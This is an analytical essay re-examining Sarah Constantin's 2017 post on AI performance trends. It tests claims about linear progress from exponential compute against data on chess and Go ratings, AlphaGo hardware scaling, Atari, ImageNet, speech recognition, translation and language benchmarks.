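# Sarah Constantin's "Performance Trends in AI": linear progress from exponential compute

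## What the essay asked and what it found

Sarah Constantin published the essay *Performance Trends in AI* on the blog Otium on 28 January 2017. She collected computer programs' scores over the years in chess, Go, Atari video games, image recognition, speech recognition, machine translation and a few other language tasks, and plotted many of them against time. She wanted to find out how much deep learning had improved performance, and whether it had changed the rate of improvement.

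Most well-known AI systems since about 2012 use deep learning, a method based on neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable weights and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's answers are right. This takes a lot of compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Compute has become steadily cheaper as the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Developers have also bought much more of it. The research group Epoch AI found in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* that the compute used for machine learning systems was doubling about every six months.

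If a deep learning program beats its predecessors while running on a hundred times the hardware, the improvement may come from the method or from the hardware. Constantin therefore asked whether deep learning systems performed better than the trend set by older methods would have predicted. They could do so through a jump, which is a sudden gain well above the earlier trend, through an acceleration, which is a faster rate of improvement from then on, or through both. Epoch AI asked much the same question in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* about recent reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. On three of four measures, the best fit had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before.

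### Straight on one scale, curved on another

The shape of a trend depends on which measure you plot. You can turn linear growth into exponential growth by exponentiating the measure, and reverse this by taking the logarithm. The computer scientist Ed Felten illustrated this with chess in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He invented a rating called ExpElo, the exponential of the ordinary chess rating, which predicts the results of games exactly as well as the original. The same chess programs have improved linearly on the ordinary rating and exponentially on ExpElo.

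Constantin's argument leans on two scales, and both of them are logarithmic.

Elo rating measures playing strength from the results of games. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, then A's expected odds are

10^(D/400) to 1.

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 200 points means odds of about 3.16 to 1, which is an expected score of 0.76 per game if a win counts one and a draw counts half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 0.64. Equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal factors. A player who gains 400 points is a 10 to 1 favourite against their former self, and one who gains 800 points is a 100 to 1 favourite.

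Log error, the negative logarithm of the error rate, serves the same purpose for tasks that have right answers. Going from 10% errors to 5% counts the same as going from 2% to 1%, because both steps halve the error rate. In accuracy, the first step is a gain of five percentage points and the second a gain of one. Accuracy also has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the systems are improving, while log error does not.

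The difference is large in practice. ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs identified what was in photographs. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser, in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), list error rates of 16.4% for 2012, 7.4% for 2014 and 2.3% for 2017. Errors fell by about a third a year in both periods, so the log scale shows no slowdown. Measured by accuracy, progress appears to slow, from a gain of 4.5 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2014 to 1.7 a year between 2014 and 2017.

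Felten preferred Elo to ExpElo because chess officials had settled on Elo long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly, 200 points apart. That is a reasonable argument about chess, but it doesn't extend far beyond it. When a reader objected that all such measures are arbitrary, Felten replied that image recognition has a clear natural measure in the error rate. This leaves open whether to take the logarithm of the error rate, and the whole dispute depends on that choice.

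A more recent essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, takes this worry further. It argues that Elo accurately measures the odds of winning, but nothing beyond beating opponents. A small difference in test scores might also correspond to a large difference in ability, or the reverse, so the scores can rank systems but not measure how far apart they are.

This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from any of Constantin's straight lines. A straight line in Elo shows steady progress in Elo, but it isn't evidence that ability, if there is such a quantity, is growing by equal amounts. Claims about sudden jumps are somewhat more reliable, because a sharp break in a series will usually remain a break when the axis is stretched unevenly, whereas the same stretching can make a linear trend exponential or an exponential one linear.

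### The verdicts, field by field

The table lists Constantin's findings and includes the later correction on images. The translation row uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much the wording of a machine translation overlaps with that of a human one.

| Field | Shape of the trend | Did deep learning bring a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Chess: roughly linear in Elo over time. Go: linear or slower in Elo as hardware grows exponentially | No. Chess had one jump, in 2008, which came with better hardware and no deep learning |
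| Atari games | Looks exponential in score relative to a human tester; plausibly linear in Elo | Unclear, for want of earlier systems to compare |
| Images | At first reading, levelling off near human accuracy; as corrected, roughly linear in log error from 2010 to 2016 | Yes, in 2012 |
| Speech | Accuracy rising roughly linearly, still far from human level | Yes, in 2011 |
| Translation | No clear trend | Unclear. Human raters preferred Google's neural system, but BLEU scores showed no evident gain |
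| Other language tasks | Roughly steady improvement | No. Neural networks did no better than the existing trend |

Constantin's answer was a clear yes for two of the six fields. She speculated that this was because deep learning suits sensory data, such as pictures and sound, better than it suits symbols.

Some of the verdicts are also less certain than they look in a table. Constantin wrote near the start that it was "not even clear" whether deep learning was a discontinuous advance in strategy games, but stated by the end that it was not. On images and speech, the two positive verdicts, Constantin was unsure whether the jumps were larger than the extra processing power alone would have produced. If they were not, the essay has no clear case of deep learning itself beating the trend.

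Constantin could have reached a firmer verdict on Atari. Researchers had published scores for older learning methods in 2012, and Eckersley and Nasser list them. In Breakout, those methods scored 5 or 6 points. The first deep learning system on the list, from 2013, reached 225 at its best, and its 2015 successor averaged 401. In Bowling, the older methods had scored 36 and 44, and the 2015 system scored 42. One year of earlier results isn't enough to establish a trend from which to measure a jump, but the comparison suggests a very large gain in some games and none in others.

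### Where the popular summary departs from the text

The essay is less neat than the claim it is known for, that exponentially growing compute yields roughly linear progress and that deep learning gave some fields a single jump without lasting acceleration.

Constantin wrote at the top of the essay that in games, exponential growth in data and computing power brought *exponential* improvements in "raw performance", which she summarized as "you get out what you put in". The claim of linear progress comes further down, in a comment on how the Go program AlphaGo gained from extra hardware, and refers to performance measured by Elo.

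These two statements sound opposed, but they describe the same line. Constantin's raw strength, Q, is the Elo rating E with the logarithm undone:

Q = 10^(E/400).

If the Elo rating E rises by the same number of points every year, raw strength Q is multiplied by the same factor every year, so it grows exponentially. If compute also doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds a fixed number of Elo points. For double the compute to give double the strength, each doubling must add 400 × log₁₀2 points, or about 120. If it adds fewer, returns are diminishing even in raw strength.

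On the list that Eckersley and Nasser compiled, the top chess program had a rating of 1,631 at the end of 1984 and 3,366 at the end of 2016. A gain of 1,735 points multiplies raw strength by about 22,000. Over the same 32 years, Moore's law gives sixteen doublings of computing power, or a factor of about 65,000. That is 108 Elo points per doubling, close to the 120 that would double a program's strength. Programmers were also improving the software, so hardware alone must have contributed less. One can describe the same record as linear progress from exponential inputs, which sounds disappointing, or as strength growing nearly in step with computing power, which sounds rather good.

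Outside games, the first half of the summary fits the essay even less well, and no single law held across fields. Constantin reported that image accuracy rose less than proportionally as processors were added. She inferred the same for language tasks from their roughly linear improvement over time, but was "not very confident" in that inference.

The second half of the summary is right about the jumps, which appear in images and speech. But "without lasting acceleration" is a claim about slopes, and Constantin did not compare the slopes before and after deep learning. In images this would hardly have been possible, since the ImageNet series had only two results from before 2012. A line that looks straight after a jump could mean that progress did not accelerate, or that it sped up at the jump and then continued at the faster rate, which is the pattern Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

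### The correction and the later posts

Constantin soon added a note at the top of the essay retracting one finding, that progress in image recognition was slowing down. That finding came from plotting accuracy, when log error would have been a better measure. She left the body of the essay unchanged, so it still says that image recognition is flattening out and may be a nearly solved problem.

Something close to the popular summary first appears in the follow-up of 20 February 2017. In it, Constantin plotted log error for six more image recognition tests and found a positive trend in all of them, with the possible exception of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Some of the lines were clearly straight, and the ImageNet results also looked straight when replotted in the same way. Constantin then compared images with chess and Go, and described the returns to computing power as roughly linear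 in both Elo and log error. If compute grows exponentially while the rating climbs by equal steps, the rating is linear in the number of doublings of compute, not in compute itself.

The best-known line of the follow-up is that the curve is "not going to bend upward". Constantin's reason was that adding GPUs (the chips on which developers train neural networks) does not make a deep learning algorithm smarter per GPU. Readers tend to leave out the optimistic half of the passage, in which Constantin reported that the return on each additional GPU had been roughly constant over the preceding few years, so doing the same thing on a larger scale should keep improving narrow AI systems for a while.

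A day later, Constantin (2017) argued in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* that AI with human-level general intelligence would need a conceptual breakthrough as well as bigger networks. This argument is separate from the one about trends and rests on what neural networks can represent, but the timing of the posts makes the two easy to confuse.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, later reused the essay's data. In June 2017 it launched a project to document progress in AI, as Davis (2017) reported in *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*. EFF explained that it had found no good single place to look up the best results on well-defined tasks, and that it wanted to know which types of AI it should start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety questions. Eckersley and Nasser built the project as a public notebook of tables and graphs. They list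 Constantin's essay among the eight sources whose data they merged into it, along with the Swedish chess ratings that Constantin had also used.

Eckersley and Nasser used the essay's measurements without taking up its interpretation. In *AI metrics*, the project's public code repository, they say that they do not know when artificial general intelligence will arrive and that the project was not meant to settle the question. EFF stopped updating the notebook after 2017, so its tables end within months of the essay's publication.

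## Chess, Go and Atari: what more hardware bought

Constantin took the chess ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other and publishes the results. The best program's rating rose in a roughly straight line except for a jump in 2008, which Constantin attributed to better hardware. Rybka, the leading program at the time, searched through possible moves in the conventional way.

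Hardware explains only part of that jump, which Grace (2013) examined in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 the Swedish testers moved to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. But they added a new version of Rybka at the same time, and two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show large jumps around then. Grace concluded that the new computers and the new program had each produced a large gain. Chess software had therefore improved suddenly years before deep learning had any success at the game.

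The only neural chess program in the essay is Giraffe, which Matthew Lai of Imperial College London created in 2015. Its rating of 2,412 was about equal to that of the best programs of the late 1990s. Constantin counted this against deep learning, but said such programs might well improve with tuning. Neural programs did improve quickly, and in December 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself and had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

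### Brundage's three adjustments

For Go, Constantin relied on the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and many commentators called this a sudden leap. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) argued that we should adjust the result for hardware, data and effort before calling it a leap.

AlphaGo used far more hardware than other Go programs. Its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, used no GPUs, and Brundage found no other Go program with more than about 36 CPUs. The smallest version of AlphaGo, with a single GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. AlphaGo may also have gained an advantage by learning from a large collection of human games on an online Go server. Between 15 and 20 people had worked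 on it, while most earlier Go programs came from individuals, pairs or small university groups.

Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than its predecessors on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested. Its victory was also less surprising to people who had extrapolated the trend. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita predicted superhuman Go programs within four years, and he was off by one year.

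These adjustments are sensible, but they don't show that deep learning brought no jump in Go. Part of Brundage's case was that other programs had been improving fast just before AlphaGo's win. Zen had briefly reached a much higher rank in January 2016, and Facebook's darkfmcts3 had climbed two or three ranks in a few months. Both programs used neural networks, so their gains aren't evidence of what the older methods would have achieved. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) also reported that AlphaGo's networks could match the best earlier programs without looking ahead, while those programs simulated thousands of games to choose a move.

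The comparison on equal hardware has another weakness, which becomes visible in DeepMind's own measurements.

### The AlphaGo hardware table

DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, giving it two seconds for each move.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
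| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

This is the evidence behind Constantin's remark that exponential growth in hardware brings only linear growth in Elo, or even less. From 8 GPUs to 280, the number of GPUs rises 35-fold and the rating rises by 278 points. That is about 180 points for each tenfold increase:

278 / log₁₀35 ≈ 180.

The number of CPUs rose 40-fold over the same range, so we can't separate the contributions of the two kinds of chip. The slope is almost the same whichever we count.

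The second GPU is an outlier: it added 557 points, more than the next 278 GPUs combined, probably because a single GPU could not evaluate positions fast enough to keep up with 48 CPUs. If we start the line at one GPU instead of eight, the slope more than doubles, to about 400 points per tenfold increase in GPUs. Whether AlphaGo's returns look proportional or steeply diminishing therefore depends on including the single-GPU result.

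It also matters for Brundage's comparison, which uses the one-GPU version. With one more GPU, AlphaGo would have been over 550 points above the level where Brundage placed Crazy Stone and Zen. For earlier Go programs, Grace found that doubling the hardware added about 100 points. So it seems more likely that deep learning produced a jump in Go than Constantin's verdict suggests.

Brundage used the same measurements to forecast AlphaGo's rating in its coming match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo would have about five minutes for each move, 150 times as long as in the tests. Extending the line gave a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016, but DeepMind had also been improving the program, so the result isn't a clean test of the extrapolation. *AlphaGo Lee*, the version that played the match, had a rating of 3,739, according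 to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

### What the slope means in odds

Eight configurations of one program are weak evidence for a general rule. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gathered far more data in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, covering 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs since 1990. For each game, they fitted a straight line to Elo ratings against the logarithm of computing power. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had planned its hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points.

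We can turn these slopes into odds of winning. Write C for compute, E for the Elo rating and b for the points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The fitted line is

E = a + b × log₁₀C,

where a is a constant. Putting this line into the formula for raw strength, Q = 10^(E/400), gives

Q ∝ C^(b/400).

For chess, the exponent b/400 is 242/400, or about 0.6. Doubling the compute adds 73 points and multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5. Doubling the odds takes about three times the compute. AlphaGo gained 180 points per tenfold increase in hardware, so its exponent is 0.45, and doubling the hardware multiplies its odds by less than 1.4.

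The odds of winning would grow in proportion to compute only if the exponent were 1, which takes 400 Elo points per tenfold increase. Constantin's claim that games show roughly linear returns to processing power therefore somewhat overstates the returns. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling compute multiplies the odds by about 1.5 instead of 2, and the difference compounds. Thompson and colleagues found that the compute used by chess programs had grown by a factor of 100 million since 1957, which at that exponent multiplies the odds by only about 70,000.

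Even a constant exponent may be too optimistic when a program's hardware improves but its algorithms don't. Grace collected experiments on three Go programs in which each doubling of computation added fewer Elo points than the one before. Chess showed the same pattern in the 1970s, when the creator of the program Belle played versions of it that differed only in how many moves ahead they looked against each other. Each extra level of search, which takes roughly six times the speed, added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less beyond that. These results support Constantin's caveat that growth in Elo might be less than linear.

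### How much credit hardware deserves

Thompson and colleagues also found that, in their data, variation in computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go ratings. They attributed the remaining 12% in chess to other causes, such as better algorithms.

That last step doesn't follow, because computing power and software both improved over the same decades. A regression on compute alone will attribute to compute the effects of anything else that rose alongside it.

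Suppose hardware adds 17 Elo points a year, better software adds another 17, and compute grows tenfold about every seven years, as it did in chess. Ratings would rise by about 240 points in seven years. A regression of ratings on compute would give a slope of 240 points per tenfold increase and could explain nearly all of the variation, even though hardware supplied only half of the gain.

Thompson and colleagues recognised that time series like these don't normally establish causes, but argued that engineers in these fields have run experiments showing that more computing power improves performance. Experiments with Belle and AlphaGo did show this, but they don't show that hardware caused 88% of the improvement.

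Grace tried to separate the contributions of hardware and software, and attributed about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware, but warned that the chess estimates were very noisy. One way to check is to compare programs on the same hardware, where Rybka 4.1 was over 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Thompson and colleagues themselves say that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have reached Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that a few years later.

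Go provides an even larger example. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, which are chips that Google designed for neural networks. Its successor, AlphaGo Master, ran on only four and had a rating of 4,858, which was 1,119 points higher. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 246 points, achieving the same gain with hardware alone would have taken about 35,000 times as much computing power.

Constantin had written that beating the hardware line would require algorithmic innovation. Master was already beating that line when the essay appeared. It had won 60 online games against professional players around the new year, although DeepMind did not publish its rating until later in 2017. Algorithms did not account for all of the reduction in power between versions. The chips in the version that beat Fan Hui had a rated power of over 40,000 watts, compared with about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind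 (2017) credited the overall improvement in efficiency to better hardware and, "more recently", to better algorithms.

### Playing compute and training compute

The AlphaGo table and the chess and Go regressions measure playing compute, which is the calculation a program does while it chooses its moves. They leave out training compute, which is the calculation used to adjust the neural network before the game. This hardly mattered for older chess programs, whose programmers wrote most of the rules by hand, but it matters a great deal for AlphaGo, because a program that has learned a lot on many chips can then play on a few.

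AlphaGo Zero, the version that followed Master, shows how much training can add. It learned entirely by playing against itself and used four TPUs during play. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It reached Master's level after 21 days and a rating of 5,185 after 40. The last 19 days added about 330 points for less than a doubling of training, far more than the 73 points per doubling in the chess regression. Two measurements from one training run are too few to establish a general rate, but they are a good reason not to apply the chess slope, which is for compute used during play, to training.

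DeepMind ran a cleaner experiment with AlphaZero. Silver (2018) plotted its ratings in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi over 700,000 training steps, always at one second per move. Because the time per move stayed fixed, the gains came from training.

OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, an image recognition program from 2012. If DeepMind also used more compute to train AlphaGo Master, the 35,000-fold reduction calculated above overstates how much AlphaGo Master's algorithms improved, because some of the reduction in compute during play would have come from the extra training.

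The compute needed to train a system can also fall. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and three months later OpenAI trained a new version that surpassed it with a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI described this as a common pattern, in which a new ability takes a great deal of compute at first and much less to reproduce later.

This limits what Constantin could conclude from Go. The line in the AlphaGo table shows how a finished network performs with more time or chips for search. It doesn't measure the effect of training a larger network for longer, which is how most of the compute in image recognition gets used. When Constantin compared the returns to processing power in the two fields, she was therefore comparing compute used for search with compute used mostly for training.

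### Atari scores are not odds

DeepMind had also trained programs to play several dozen Atari video games. To compare results across games, researchers convert each program's score into a percentage:

(program's score − random play) / (human tester's score − random play).

Random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. Constantin observed that AI scores seemed to be rising exponentially, and suggested that the trend would "plausibly" be linear in Elo, as exponential growth in raw strength is.

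This is an analogy, and the essay gives no derivation for it. In Elo's formula, a player's expected score is the share of the points they should win against a particular opponent. An Atari score is the number of points a program collects from the game. If one program averages 400 points and another 200, the ratio is 2 to 1, but the odds that the first outscores the second depend on how much their scores vary. The first will win practically every time if the scores hardly vary, but the second may win nearly half the time if they vary widely from one attempt to the next. To get a real Elo rating, one would have to compare the programs' scores attempt by attempt and count the wins.

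In a game where the human tester did little better than random play, the denominator of the percentage is tiny, so a competent program can score thousands of per cent. A few such games can dominate the mean, which makes the median the safer measure. In early 2016 Brundage put the mean across games at around 600%, but described the median only as well above 100%.

The Atari results didn't clearly follow an exponential trend. In the spring of 2016, Brundage drew a straight line and an exponential curve through them and predicted a median score of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. Two new DeepMind results landed in that range, one near the bottom and one near the top. Brundage thought they might point to exponential improvement, and predicted with 80% confidence that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017.

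The forecast came true, but much of the gain came from more compute. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reported that a system called Ape-X had reached a median of 434%, up from about 150% for the best comparable system of 2016. Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best result on resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%, from a system called Rainbow. So the record nearly tripled in a year, but scores rose by only about half with resources held roughly constant. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, said that comparing Ape-X with earlier systems was mostly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers".

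Rainbow was still an advance in method. Brundage and Bellemare estimated from published graphs that it reached the same median score as A3C, a leading algorithm from 2016, with about a twentieth as much game experience.

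## Images, speech and language: where deep learning brought a jump

Images and speech were the two fields where Constantin thought deep learning had clearly beaten the earlier trend. Her main evidence on images was the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph and made an error only if all five were wrong.

The best program of 2010 got 28.2% of ImageNet photographs wrong, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* by the research group AI Impacts. In 2011 every program still got at least 25% wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group, got only 16.4% wrong.

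The size of this jump depends on the scale used to plot the error rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates it at three years of progress at the earlier rate using the error rate itself, four years using its logarithm, and six using its reciprocal. All three estimates are based on only two earlier contests.

### A slowdown that came from the scale

Image accuracy levelled off after 2012, and Constantin took this to mean that progress was slowing as programs reached human level. Programs had reached human level on this test. The better of the human annotators got 5.1% of the photographs wrong, while *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) gives an error rate of 3.08% for the best system by May 2016.

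But accuracy has to level off as it nears 100%, which is why Constantin later switched to log error. Progress is a straight line on that scale when programs eliminate the same fraction of their errors every year.

On CIFAR-10, a test that uses tiny colour photographs, the best program's accuracy rose from 80% in 2011 to 90.5% in 2012, and from 93.7% in 2014 to 96.5% in 2015, according to the public list *Classification datasets results*. The first gain was more than ten points and the second less than three, but the error rate fell by roughly half both times, from 20% to 9.5% and from 6.3% to 3.5%. Log error therefore fell by about 0.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

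Measured by log error, the 2012 ImageNet jump also looks more like the start of a faster trend than a one-off gain. Errors fell by at most 11% between 2010 and 2011, then by about a third in 2012 and about a third a year after that until 2017. One year of earlier progress is a very weak baseline, but the limited evidence goes against the popular claim that there was no lasting acceleration.

Constantin also concluded that more hardware gave diminishing returns in image recognition, based on an experiment by the Chinese company Baidu that measured accuracy against training time with different numbers of GPUs. This conclusion has the same flaw, because accuracy near its limit can only show diminishing returns. When Constantin later called the returns roughly linear in log error, she inferred this from straight-line trends over time and Moore's law, without measuring how much compute the programs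 had used.

Log error can flatten artificially too. If some labels are wrong, as some of ImageNet's were, even a perfect program will appear to make errors. Years of competition on the same photographs might also have produced programs that did well only on those photographs. To check this for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but gains on the old photographs corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. So the steady progress Constantin found after her correction was real.

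### MNIST, the possible exception

Of the six image tests in the follow-up, only MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, lacked a clear upward trend. The error rates below are Constantin's, and the dates after 1998 come from *Classification datasets results*. Log error here is the negative natural logarithm of the error rate, so 0.75% gives −ln(0.0075) = 4.89.

| Year | Error rate | Log error |
|---|---|---|
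| 1998 | about 0.75% | 4.89 |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 5.52 |
| 2006 | 0.39% | 5.55 |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 6.07 |
| 2013 | 0.21% | 6.17 |

Constantin wrote that errors took five years to halve and then 20 years to halve again. That doesn't fit her own figures, because 20 years from 2003 would be 2023, six years after she published the essay. She had apparently counted both periods from 1998. The second halving took about ten years, so progress slowed to half its earlier speed rather than the quarter her wording implies.

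We may learn little about deep learning even from this slowdown. The test contains 10,000 digits, so the improvement from 0.23% to 0.21% is two more digits read correctly. No later program on the list, which runs to 2016, beats 0.21%, and some of the digits still misread are hard for people to read too. We also can't use MNIST to measure a jump from deep learning, because the best programs of 1998 were already convolutional networks, the same type of neural network as AlexNet.

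### Speech: one jump, and a scale left uncorrected

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Older programs treated speech as a sequence of short sound units and used a statistical model called a hidden Markov model to find the most likely sequence. Their error rates on conversational speech had levelled off well above 10%. In 2011 researchers kept the hidden Markov model but used a deep neural network to identify the sounds, and errors dropped abruptly. By 2016 Microsoft had reached a word error rate of 6.3% on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded phone conversations.

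Constantin concluded that speech recognition accuracy was by then rising roughly linearly and was still far from human level. The claim of linear progress needs the same correction as it did for images. If a program's error rate falls from 20% to 15%, then to 10%, then to 5%, its accuracy rises by five points each time, but its log error falls by 0.29, then 0.41, then 0.69. So if speech accuracy really was rising linearly, progress was accelerating when measured by log error, which Constantin came to prefer. Her follow-up replotted only the image results, so she never drew this conclusion.

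How close speech recognition came to human accuracy depended on the recordings. In 2015 a leading system made nearly twice as many errors as people on noisy speech, but fewer than people on sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Translation, measured on one test

Constantin found no improvement in the top BLEU scores she gathered for machine translation, and thought it unclear whether neural networks raised BLEU scores at all. The scores here are multiplied by 100, as is usual. At OpenMT, a contest for translation programs, the best scores for translation into English in 2008 were 48 from Arabic, 32 from Urdu and 30 from Chinese. In 2012 they were 40 from Arabic, 32 from Chinese, 27 from Farsi, 24 from Dari and 11 from Korean. Google's new neural system of 2016 scored 40.4 from English into French and 26.3 from English into German.

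We can't answer the question from these figures. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, so the score depends on how difficult the text is, how many human translations it is compared with, and how much the wording can vary in the target language. Google's system scored 14 points higher in French than in German. The Arabic score may have dropped from 48 to 40 only because the 2012 texts were harder.

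A trend is visible only when the test stays the same. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016), a talk given six months before the essay, compared the best system of 2007 with one from 2014 on the same English–German text. The score rose from 14.6 to 23.6, or more than a point a year, without neural networks. The talk also tracked the University of Edinburgh's own systems on a single English–German test, and a later version with the same title (Sennrich, 2018) adds the neural results for 2015 and 2017.

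| Type of system | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

Phrase-based systems join translations of short phrases, and syntax-based systems also use grammatical structure. The neural system went from last place to first in a year. Edinburgh's older systems would have taken more than four years to gain its 2016 lead of 2.6 points at their rate of progress since 2013, or two years at the longer-run rate.

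On the 2015 translation contest's English–German test, Edinburgh's basic neural system scored 22.0, against 24.4 for the syntax-based one. It moved ahead only when the team split rare words into pieces and trained it on extra German text that another program had translated into English. Combining four networks then raised the score to 26.5. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural systems first or tied for first in seven of eight language directions at that year's main translation contest, among entries that used only the permitted training data.

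*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (September 2016) made a similar comparison. The next table combines its scores with those that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) reported for the Transformer five months after Constantin's essay. All the scores come from the same two test sets.

| System | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
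| Google neural, eight networks combined (2016) | 41.2 | 26.3 |
| Transformer, one network (2017) | 41.8 | 28.4 |

Google had published gains of 4.2 and 5.6 points over phrase-based translation four months before the essay, so Constantin could have counted translation as a third field where deep learning brought a jump.

She also misread Google's human ratings, writing that raters had found the neural translations "60-87% better". The percentages measure how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed. For example, raters of English-to-Spanish translations gave the old system 4.885 out of 6, the neural system 5.428 and human translators 5.504. The neural system's rating was 11% higher than the old system's, which was enough to close 87% of the gap.

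Earlier neural translators mostly processed a sentence one word after another, which made training slow. In the Transformer, a neural network design, each word draws information directly from all the others through a mechanism called attention, so the chips can process all the words in a training sentence at once. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their larger English–German model took as much training compute as a single Google network, about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, yet it scored 28.4 and Google's scored 24.6. Extra compute therefore doesn't explain the 3.8-point improvement, which makes the comparison an unusually clean answer to Constantin's question about methods and hardware.

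Scores on the English–German test soon rose further. NLP-progress' *Machine translation* lists 35.0 in 2018 for a Transformer also trained on back-translated text, the kind of extra data Edinburgh had used.

### Three small language tests

For other language tasks, Constantin used tables kept by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and found that deep learning had done no better than the existing trend.

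The first task was a set of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In one, the correct match for "mason" and "stone" is "carpenter" and "wood". Constantin described programs' scores as rising roughly linearly to the average applicant's level of 57%. But in ACL's *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*, the record reached 56.1% in 2006, and no later program listed beats it. The list also includes no deep learning programs, as Constantin noted, so the results couldn't show whether deep learning did better or worse than the trend.

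Constantin was right about the second task, in which a program gets a question and a set of sentences and has to rank the sentences that contain the answer highest. A perfect ranking scores 1. In ACL's *Question Answering (State of the art)*, the best score before neural networks was 0.709, in 2013, and the first neural network scored 0.711 a year later. By 2016 the record had risen to 0.780, a gain of about 0.024 a year since 2013, which is slightly slower than the 0.032 a year between 2004 and 2013.

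The third task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best program in ACL's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, from 2013, uses matrix factorization and is right 80.4% of the time. The best neural networks on the list reach 78.6%.

### What happened to the guess about symbols

Constantin guessed from these results that deep learning suits sensory data better than symbols. She thought the neural networks of the time resembled the parts of the brain that process sight and sound. She also wondered whether people could do things with concepts and principles that existing algorithms could not.

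Translation was already a counterexample, since its input and output are both words. The amount of training data seems to explain the pattern better. ImageNet provided over a million labelled photographs, and Google's English–French system learned from 36 million pairs of sentences. The paraphrase test provided only 4,076 pairs, too few for a neural network that starts with no knowledge of English to learn much of the language.

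Researchers got around this by first training a network to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of ordinary text, then adapting it to each task. Nobody could have predicted this method from the tables of January 2017. Google's BERT, a Transformer trained in this way, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 72.8 for a similar model that OpenAI had released earlier that year (*BERT*, 2018). The larger of two versions of BERT did better on every task, and the difference was greatest where there was little training data, as we would expect if lack of data had been holding neural networks back.

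Scores on two of Constantin's three tests later made the jump she hadn't found. On question answering, a Transformer scored 0.950 in 2020. The gap to a perfect score had shrunk by a quarter between 2013 and 2016, and by more than three quarters between 2016 and 2020. On paraphrases, NTMC-Community's *Paraphrase identification* reports more than 90% accuracy for a 2019 system, so that system made fewer than half as many errors as the 2013 record holder.

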